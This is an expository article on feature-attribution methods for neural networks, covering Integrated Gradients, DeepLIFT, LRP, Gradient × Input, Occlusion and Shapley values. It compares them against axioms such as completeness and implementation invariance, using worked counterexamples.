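# Comparing feature-attribution methods for neural networks: axioms, approximation quality and the findings of Ancona et al.

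## Feature attribution and the methods compared

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the model's score for "goldfinch", and gives each part of the input a signed number for its contribution to that output. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor may want to see them before trusting a network's diagnosis from a scan. Researchers have applied such methods to photographs, text, DNA sequences and molecules.

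Dozens of feature-attribution methods exist, and they differ enormously in how much computation they need. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) derived Integrated Gradients from a short list of formal requirements in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This method runs the network tens or hundreds of times for one explanation, while Gradient × Input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT need only a single backward pass. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the four methods are closely related and measured how they compare in practice in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. If the faster methods give nearly the same numbers, there is little reason to use the slower one, although two methods can agree and both be misleading.

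### The attribution problem

A neural network takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_N), its input features, and computes one or more outputs. For an image, the features are pixel intensities; for text, they are the components of the vectors (embeddings) that represent the words. The user picks one output, S(x), to explain. In a classifier this is usually the score of the correct class. A feature-attribution method then returns N attributions R₁, …, R_N, which are positive for features that raised the output and negative for features that lowered it. Arranged in the shape of the input, the attributions form an attribution map, usually a heatmap with red for positive and blue for negative. A colour pixel has three features and a word has many more, so Ancona and colleagues sum the attributions within each pixel or word to get a single value.

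Attribution also needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features and is often all zeros. The methods below explain, exactly or approximately, the difference between the output at x and the output at x′. Sundararajan and colleagues define every attribution relative to a baseline.

Attributions for a classifier depend on whether one explains its raw scores, called logits, or the probabilities that its last step computes from them. In the DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero for both features, where the probability is 0.5. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the probability is again practically 1, but the features share the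 rise equally, so x₁ gets only 0.25 even though its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the logit.

### Five methods and the Shapley value

Gradient × Input is the simplest. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, and yields the partial derivative of the output with respect to every feature at once. Each derivative times the value of its feature is the attribution:

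Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

The formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero, because the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output changes as the feature goes from zero to its actual value.

Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line that leads there from the baseline:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum approximates the integral. The program takes m evenly spaced points on the line, runs a forward and a backward pass at each, averages the m gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

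Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is older. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score itself and pass it back through the network. In an ordinary layer, unit i sends unit j the weighted activation zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Unit j adds up what it receives, plus a constant bⱼ (its bias), to get zⱼ, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. On the way back, the ε rule divides the relevance rⱼ of unit j among its inputs in proportion to what each had sent:

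rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

The small constant ε keeps the fraction from growing without bound when zⱼ is close to zero. The procedure starts by setting the target output's relevance to its score and every other output's relevance to zero. It ends at the input features, whose relevances are the attributions. These may not sum to the target's score. At each unit, the bias absorbs or adds a share of roughly bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance, and ε absorbs a little more, or nearly all of it if ε is very large.

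DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network. One forward pass on the baseline records a reference activation for every unit, and a second records the activations on the actual input. The backward pass then proceeds as it would for an ordinary gradient, except at the nonlinearities. There the Rescale rule puts a ratio in place of the derivative, the change in the unit's output over the change in its input:

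g = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

Here f is the nonlinearity, z is its input in the actual run and z′ is its input in the baseline run. The multiplier mᵢ is the product of the weights and ratios along each path from feature i to the output, summed over all paths. The attribution is Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ. When z and z′ are nearly equal, the ordinary derivative replaces the ratio to avoid division by a tiny number.

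Occlusion-1 uses no gradients at all. It sets one feature to the baseline, which Ancona and colleagues take to be zero, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who moved a grey patch across an image and measured how the class probability changed. The size of the patch affects the result. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the attribution map is concentrated on the main subject of the picture only when the patches are large. Occlusion-1 uses the smallest possible patch, a single feature.

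The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the joint winnings of a group among the players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one by one, in some order, noting how much the output changes when the turn of feature i comes. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all N! orders. With v(T) for the output when only the features in the set T have their actual values, this comes to

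φᵢ = Σ over sets T without i of [ |T|! (N − |T| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Computing the exact sum requires the network's output for all 2ᴺ sets of features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. One can sample orderings of the features instead, but each ordering takes N runs of the network, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

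DeepLIFT's second rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit and, borrowing from the Shapley value, averages the effect of each with and without the other. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x₁, and so does Rescale on the small network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to compute the minimum. The Shapley value and RevealCancel give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the IG and Shapley answers "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues tested only Rescale, so their findings on DeepLIFT do not extend to RevealCancel. RevealCancel was the better rule in the handwritten-digit experiments of Shrikumar and colleagues.

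### A worked example

The DeepLIFT paper includes a network small enough to work through by hand. Its output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), where max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinearity. The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. Moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide between x₁ and x₂.

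| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Attributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | m (often 20–300) | m | ½ and ½ |
| ε-LRP | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion-1 | N + 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value, exact | 2ᴺ | 0 | ½ and ½ |

Gradient × Input returns zeros because the function is flat at (1, 1). ε-LRP assigns the whole score to the output bias because the hidden unit is inactive. Occlusion-1 also returns zeros, since either feature alone keeps the output at 1 and removing one changes nothing. IG gives each feature ½ because it averages the slope along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the slope with respect to each feature is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. DeepLIFT gets the same ½ in one step by dividing the drop in the ReLU's output, which is 1, by the drop in its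 input, which is 2.

### Slope and contribution

Why multiply the gradient by the input at all? The first reason on offer was cosmetic, as the product gave sharper maps. Ancona and colleagues argue that there is a better one, and that the gradient and the product measure different things. Their example is a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The gradients of the two investments are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better invested in the second, which returns nearly ten times as much. Suppose the investor had put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, which is an error because the two would then not add up to the total.) The first investment contributed far more, so ranking by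 contribution reverses the ranking by gradient.

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. The distinction is sound, but the terms are a little confusing because many other authors use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction. A gradient describes how to change the input to move the output, which is useful for constructing an adversarial example, an image altered almost invisibly so that the network misclassifies it. It does not account for the output the network gave. Bach and colleagues had already objected to gradient maps because the derivative at a point has no direct relation to the value there. The methods in the table's first five rows all aim to measure contribution, and they give identical answers on a linear model such as this one with a zero baseline.

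### The baseline and its price

In the investment example, zero dollars is an obvious baseline, but few other inputs have such an obvious one. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A baseline can only imitate that comparison, because an ordinary network needs a number for every input and cannot run with a feature missing unless someone retrains it. The baseline therefore has to be a possible input value, and Ancona and colleagues point out that this makes a feature that happens to have the baseline value indistinguishable from one that is absent.

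IG multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature equal to its baseline value gets exactly zero attribution, whatever the network does with it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels receive no credit under a black baseline although they very likely helped the network to recognise it. The problem is worse in skin-cancer images, where dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline because it would leave the lesion with almost no attribution. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but would get no importance from IG with a zero baseline. They reasonably add that a baseline is meant to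 do this, since nobody wants a method to highlight missing features. The other methods share the property, each with respect to its own baseline.

A zero baseline can represent different images, depending on how the pixels are scaled. Shrikumar and colleagues use zero for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the background of their images is zero. Ancona and colleagues also use zero, but they scale the pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke. This makes their baseline a uniform mid-grey, so the empty background can receive nonzero attributions.

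An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG gives each feature ½ with baseline (0, 0), but gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second with baseline (1, 0). Neither answer is wrong, because x₁ has the same value in the second baseline as in the input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in brain imaging, geoscience and photograph classification in which different baselines also produced different attributions.

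There is no agreed way to choose a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want one that gives an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of the alteration would then appear in the attributions. They recommend a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, although the embedding is not a valid input. Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class. The two criteria conflict because the probability at the boundary in a two-class problem is one half, not zero. Morasso and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data.

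Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternative baselines for images and find a drawback in each. The image farthest from the input in pixel values avoids the zero-credit problem but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, though averaging over many draws helps. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, average over baselines taken from a dataset, so that no single pixel value always receives zero credit. The user must still choose a distribution, though this may be a more natural choice than a single baseline.

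### Why the methods are hard to compare

Even with the same baseline, two methods may give different maps of the same prediction, and there is usually no known correct attribution to compare them with. The correct attribution depends on what the trained network does, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) stresses that nobody knows this in advance, since networks pick up shortcuts that no person would think of. An outline of the object therefore cannot stand in for the correct attribution. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which IG also marks the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

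Attribution methods can be tested on data built so that the correct attribution is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background never predicts the class, so any credit it receives counts as an error. This is a good test for that kind of error, but a network could in principle recognise a square from one corner, and the "correct" map of the whole shape would then be wrong too.

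Judging by eye is no safer. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations, and so may mark down a method for faithfully reporting that a network behaves oddly. Sundararajan and colleagues found such a case in a chemistry network, where IG gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours. The cause was the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of the pairs they belonged to, although the result had looked like a fault in the method. In the black camera example the fault does lie with the method, and a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the map alone. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still called for measures that separate the failings of an attribution method from those of the network, and proposed one.

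Altering the input introduces another possible cause of a change in the output. The score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the possible causes, so they started with properties that any acceptable method should have.

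## The axioms and which methods satisfy them

Mathematicians call such starting requirements axioms. A method satisfies an axiom only if it does so for every network, input and baseline, so a single small counterexample is enough to show that it fails. Finding one doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues modelled their approach on the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. The demands correspond to the input features and the cost to the output. Implementation invariance has no explicit counterpart there, because economists work with the cost function itself and don't consider how it is computed.

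### Six axioms and the reasons for them

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

R₁ + … + R_N = S(x) − S(x′)

The DeepLIFT paper calls completeness summation-to-delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so a feature with an attribution of −0.2 lowered the output by 0.2. This matters most when people use the model's output as a number and not only to pick the top class. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit data.

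Completeness also guards against a fault that *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes in methods that remove one feature at a time. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both get too little credit, as with Occlusion-1 in the worked example above. If the output needs both features, removing either one reduces it to zero, so both get too much credit. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), Occlusion-1 gives each feature 1, so the attributions sum to 2 although the output is only 1.

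Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution, since nothing else can have changed the output. Sensitivity(b), also called dummy, requires that if the function does not depend on a feature, whatever the values of the others, that feature must get zero attribution.

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function, meaning that their outputs agree on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that attribution is defined as dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which does not refer to anything inside the network. They add that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so two different settings can compute the same function. The random starting point may decide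 which setting training reaches, and the explanation should not depend on this. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends IG to pairs of interacting features, similarly argues that without the axiom, attributions may encode unimportant details of a model's structure.

Linearity requires that if a model computes a weighted sum of two others, a · S₁ + b · S₂, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) motivates the axiom with an ensemble, a group of models that vote with fixed weights.

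Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output, as with x₁ and x₂ in any function of x₁ + x₂. Symmetry preservation requires that symmetric features get the same attribution whenever they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

The proof takes two lines. Write q(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the straight line from baseline to input. The chain rule gives the first line and the fundamental theorem of calculus the second:

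q′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Σᵢ Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ q′(α) dα = q(1) − q(0) = S(x) − S(x′)

The argument also works for a curved path, so completeness gives no reason to prefer the straight line. The argument does need the derivatives to exist along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, which is not quite enough. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function has a kink only where x₁ = x₂, a negligible part of the plane, but the whole straight path lies there, so IG is undefined.

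In practice a finite sum replaces the integral, so completeness holds only approximately, and measuring how closely it holds is a way to check the calculation. For example, in a language model that Sundararajan and colleagues examined in 2016, the probability of the next word, "than", was 0.5307 and the attributions summed to 0.5322.

Sundararajan and colleagues also wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), reasoning that if only one feature has changed from the baseline, it must receive the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues corrected this, noting that the inference also requires unchanged features to receive zero attribution. IG guarantees this through the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and so does any path method whose path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction between baseline and input. Other methods may give the credit to an unchanged feature.

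Their example uses the function x₁ · x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0) and a path that runs through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). The second feature rises to 1 and returns to 0 along this path, and its attribution is −1. The first feature's attribution is 1. The output is 0 at both ends, so this does not violate Sensitivity(a), but subtracting x₁ from the function produces a violation. For x₁ · x₂ − x₁, the same path gives 0 to the first feature and −1 to the second. The attributions sum to −1, which is the change in output, but the first feature gets no attribution even though it is the only one that differs between the baseline and the input.

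Designers of new path methods have to allow for this. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) attributes a model's output to genetic variants along a path based on a cohort of people. It requires every variant's value to stay between its values at the two ends of the path, because a variant whose value changed and then returned to where it started could otherwise receive attribution.

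### A function that goes flat

A function of one variable is enough to refute Gradient × Input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at 2 is zero and Gradient × Input assigns the feature 0. This violates both Sensitivity(a) and completeness. IG and DeepLIFT assign the feature the full 1, for the same reasons as in the earlier two-feature version. Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value also assign it 1, because with only one feature they both equal the total change in output.

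Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding the problem by using a baseline, but LRP's ε rule has no baseline. The hidden unit is inactive, as in the earlier example, so the rule gives the feature zero attribution whether or not it assigns a share to the output bias.

No method that uses only the network's behaviour near the input can satisfy both Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b). Near x = 2, f equals the constant function 1, so such a method would give both functions the same attribution. But Sensitivity(b) requires a zero attribution for the constant function, and Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero one for f. IG also uses the network's behaviour further from the input, so it may give different attributions to two networks that agree only near the input. Implementation invariance permits this because, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states, it concerns only networks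 that agree everywhere.

The outputs of large networks do flatten in this way. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs, scaled each from black up to full brightness and measured an image classifier's score for the top class. The scores all levelled off, for most photographs at about a fifth of full brightness, and so did the logits. In the gradient map for a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so they were not necessary for the high score. The maps showed only the size of the gradient, without multiplying it by the input, but multiplying by the input cannot restore a gradient that has vanished.

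### Two networks, one function

Implementation invariance takes two networks to refute. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Networks A and B compute the same function, although A subtracts the 1 in its final unit and B subtracts it earlier, on the x₁ branch. When x₁ is at least 1, the final ReLU receives the same input in both networks. When x₁ is below 1, that input is zero or negative in both, so both return 0. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

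IG gives both networks the same attributions. Along the path (3α, α), each network outputs 0 up to the halfway point, and after that its slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The average slopes over the whole path are ½ and −½, and multiplying them by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5).

DeepLIFT gives different attributions for networks A and B. In A, both inner ReLUs have a ratio of 1. The final ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 3 · ½ = 1.5 and −1 · ½ = −0.5. In B, the input of the inner ReLU on x₁ goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔, while the final ReLU has a ratio of 1. The attributions are therefore 3 · ⅔ = 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness on both networks, but it violates implementation invariance because the attributions differ.

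Sundararajan and colleagues explain this by noting that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite changes. Their explanation is right, but the inequality they print to express it is wrong, because its middle terms cancel and its two sides are always equal. The ratios multiply correctly in a chain of one-variable functions. The problem arises when two signals meet in one unit, because the unit's ratio then applies to both of them. In A, the subtraction takes place in the shared final unit, so it affects the attributions of both features, whereas in B it affects only the attribution of x₁.

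DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance also makes it violate Sensitivity(b) and symmetry preservation. A third network that computes A − B outputs 0 for every input. Its final step is a weighted sum, so its DeepLIFT attributions are those of A minus those of B, which at (3, 1) gives −0.5 and 0.5. This violates Sensitivity(b), because the output depends on neither feature. More generally, any method that satisfies both linearity and Sensitivity(b) must be implementation invariant, because it has to give zero attributions to the difference of two equivalent networks. If x₂ enters both A and B with a weight of ⅓, the input (3, 3) produces the same internal values as before, so the attributions are again −0.5 and 0.5. This violates symmetry preservation, because the two features have equal values and are interchangeable when the output is always 0.

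### LRP and the treatment of biases

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for A and B. Whether it does depends on a detail of the rule. LRP is meant to satisfy conservation, which requires the relevance entering a layer to equal the relevance leaving it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) calls this a particularly strong requirement because it can apply to every neuron, not just to the network as a whole. But a unit's total includes its bias, which is not an input feature. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), LRP conserves relevance from layer to layer if the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out. In the form Ancona and colleagues analyse, the biases stay in the denominator and absorb some of the relevance.

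The LRP figures below are calculated from these two versions of the rule, with ε small enough to ignore, and do not come from any of the papers.

Suppose first that biases absorb no relevance. The final unit of A has a relevance of 1 and receives weighted activations of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so it passes back 3/2 and −1/2. Each inner unit has only one input, so the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). The final unit of B receives 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so it passes back 2 and −1. LRP's attributions then differ between the networks exactly as DeepLIFT's do.

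Suppose instead that the biases also receive a share of the attribution. In A, the total in the final unit is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the unit passes back 3 and −1, and the bias receives the other −1. In B, the final unit passes back 2 and −1. The inner unit on x₁ has a total of 3 − 1 = 2, of which x₁ contributed 3, so x₁ gets 2 · 3/2 = 3. The attributions are (3, −1) for both networks, so they are invariant, but they sum to 2 while the output is 1.

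| Method | Network A | Network B | Sum (output change is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| ε-LRP, biases absorb relevance | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| LRP, biases left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Shapley value | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |

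Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP and Gradient × Input coincide when all nonlinearities are ReLUs, so on such networks ε-LRP inherits implementation invariance from the gradient. It loses this invariance with other nonlinearities. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals ½ + ½ · tanh(x/2), so a network can compute it with either a sigmoid unit or a tanh unit with an output bias of ½. At x = 2, both networks output 0.88. ε-LRP attributes all 0.88 to the feature in the sigmoid network, but only 0.38 in the tanh network, where the bias receives the other 0.5.

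When LRP leaves out the biases, the attributions sum to the whole score instead of its change from the baseline. For the model x + 5 at x = 3, this version of LRP attributes 8 to the feature, even though changing the feature from a baseline of 0 to 3 raises the output by only 3.

A third option is to report the biases separately. FullGrad (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) splits the output exactly into a term for the input gradient and a term for the biases. On A and B, it would show the missing −1 as a contribution of the bias. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* cites their theorem on why the second term is necessary. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant as long as the same units are active. A map with one number per feature that is also constant under this condition cannot, in general, account for the whole output.

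### Is invariance the right demand?

A and B compute the same function in different ways. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism inside a network, and not only its function, might want an explanation that distinguishes them. For that purpose, invariance is a defect because it guarantees that the explanation does not reflect the mechanism.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes close to this position. It describes the use of internal structure as a strength of propagation methods such as LRP, because it allows good explanations with one forward and one backward pass. It also says that LRP avoids the erratic jumps of gradients in deep networks because it does not rely on gradients. That cannot be true of the ε rule on ReLU networks, where LRP is the same as Gradient × Input, but it may be true of other rules. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* describes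 a rule with a parameter γ. At γ = 0, the rule gives the typically noisy Gradient × Input maps, and larger values of γ give steadier maps that are closer to the Shapley value.

The objection is valid, but a list of input attributions is a poor way to describe a mechanism. DeepLIFT's attributions of (2, −1) don't show that B subtracts 1 on the branch of x₁, and without A for comparison, a reader would have little reason to suspect that the internal layout had affected them. It is better to examine the internal units directly. Lundstrom and colleagues describe how to do this with IG by measuring how much of each feature's attribution flows through a given neuron. The amounts for all the neurons in a layer add up to the feature's ordinary IG attribution. Networks that compute the same function can differ in this breakdown, as they should, while having the same totals.

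In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues considered examining a network's internals, as one would examine code written by a person. They described this as the natural first idea but thought it would be hard because a network's reasoning is spread over many units, so they probed the network with altered inputs instead.

The practical concern behind the axiom is less serious than it sounds, at least for DeepLIFT. Reordering the units of a layer does not change the function a ReLU network computes. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. Training can easily produce networks that differ in these ways, but DeepLIFT gives them identical attributions because the constant cancels and the order of a sum does not matter. A and B differ in a more unusual way, and their outputs match only because the final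 ReLU removes the difference.

Invariance also depends on what one holds fixed. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* acknowledges that its method is not invariant, because it works on a learned embedding of the genotype and equivalent networks may have different embeddings. According to the paper, all methods that work on embeddings share this limitation. IG on text, for example, is invariant if the word vectors count as the input, but not if the words do. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows a path set by a causal graph of the features, proves invariance for models that share a graph, and changing the graph is meant to change the attributions.

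### The methods against the axioms

The entries below follow from the definitions and proofs in the papers that introduced or analysed each method, and from the counterexamples above. "Yes" means the axiom holds wherever the method is defined. The LRP entries apply when ε is negligible and the score is not exactly zero.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
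|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ε-LRP, biases absorb relevance | no | no | ReLU networks only | ReLU networks only | yes | ReLU networks only |
| LRP, biases left out | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes, unless units multiply signals | yes, unless units multiply signals | no | no | yes | no |
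| Occlusion-1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, exact | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Other summaries rate DeepLIFT and LRP more favorably. In one table, Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with its standard rules as implementation invariant, but in another they list both methods as only conditionally invariant. Networks A and B contain only ReLUs and weighted sums, so the first table's unqualified "yes" is wrong for Rescale. Sarpong and Commey also say that DeepLIFT satisfies Sensitivity(b). It satisfies a weaker version, in which a feature with no connection to the output gets zero attribution, but the full axiom also covers features whose effects cancel inside the network.

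Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail even Sensitivity(a) on network A because they block negative signals on the way back through a ReLU. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the signal returning to x₂ is negative, so both methods give x₂ an attribution of zero.

IG and the exact Shapley value both satisfy all six axioms but give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂), so singling out one of them requires a further condition.

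## Whether the axioms single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms lead to one practical method, IG. They first narrowed the candidates to path methods, which work like IG but may take any route from the baseline to the input, and then used symmetry to pick the straight line. Both steps had gaps, which later work closed by adding conditions, some much less obvious than the original six axioms.

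### The 2017 argument

A path method starts with a curve γ(t) that leaves the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the input at t = 1. The attribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂S(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

Each small step along the curve changes the output slightly, and the formula assigns each feature the part of that change that came from its own movement. On the straight line, γᵢ′(t) is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the formula becomes IG.

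The route from the baseline to the input can greatly change the attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), raising x₁ first leaves the minimum at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit. Raising x₂ first gives all the credit to x₁.

The first step of the argument rests on a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Sundararajan and colleagues took it to mean that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that, under linearity and Sensitivity(b), a feature's attribution can depend only on the input, the baseline and the function's partial derivative with respect to that feature. This follows from the same subtraction used for equivalent networks in the previous section. If two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to feature i everywhere,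 their difference does not depend on feature i. Sensitivity(b) then makes the feature's attribution zero for the difference, so by linearity its attribution is the same for both functions.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the second step with the function x₁ · x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). When the path is drawn in the unit square, the attribution of x₁ is the area below it and that of x₂ is the area above it. Along the curve x₂ = x₁², these are ⅓ and ⅔, although the two features are interchangeable. The diagonal gives each feature ½.

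Some crooked paths also cut the square into equal halves, so the general proof needs a function tailored to the path. Wherever a path leaves the diagonal and later returns, Sundararajan and colleagues build a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant before and after it. The feature that lags on that stretch then gets the larger attribution, which violates symmetry.

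### Where the argument fails

Friedman's theorem applies to costs that are zero when nobody demands anything and never fall when someone demands more, and it assumes that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues found that it does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output can fall when a feature increases and negative attributions are normal.

Their counterexample is a path that doubles back, like the detour in the previous section that gave x₂ an attribution of −1 for x₁ · x₂, although the product never decreases as either feature rises. A monotone path cannot produce a negative attribution for such a function, because both factors in the path formula are zero or positive, and neither can an average of monotone paths. Economists exclude the detour because it would give someone a negative bill, but the four axioms do not exclude it for networks. When Lundstrom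 and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether every method that satisfies the axioms is an average of paths, monotone or not. They also found the same gap in two later uniqueness proofs that had borrowed from the cost-sharing literature.

The second step fails for a simpler reason. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The 2017 proof considers a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, where every feature matches every other. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the axiom doesn't apply, so it doesn't restrict how the path bends.

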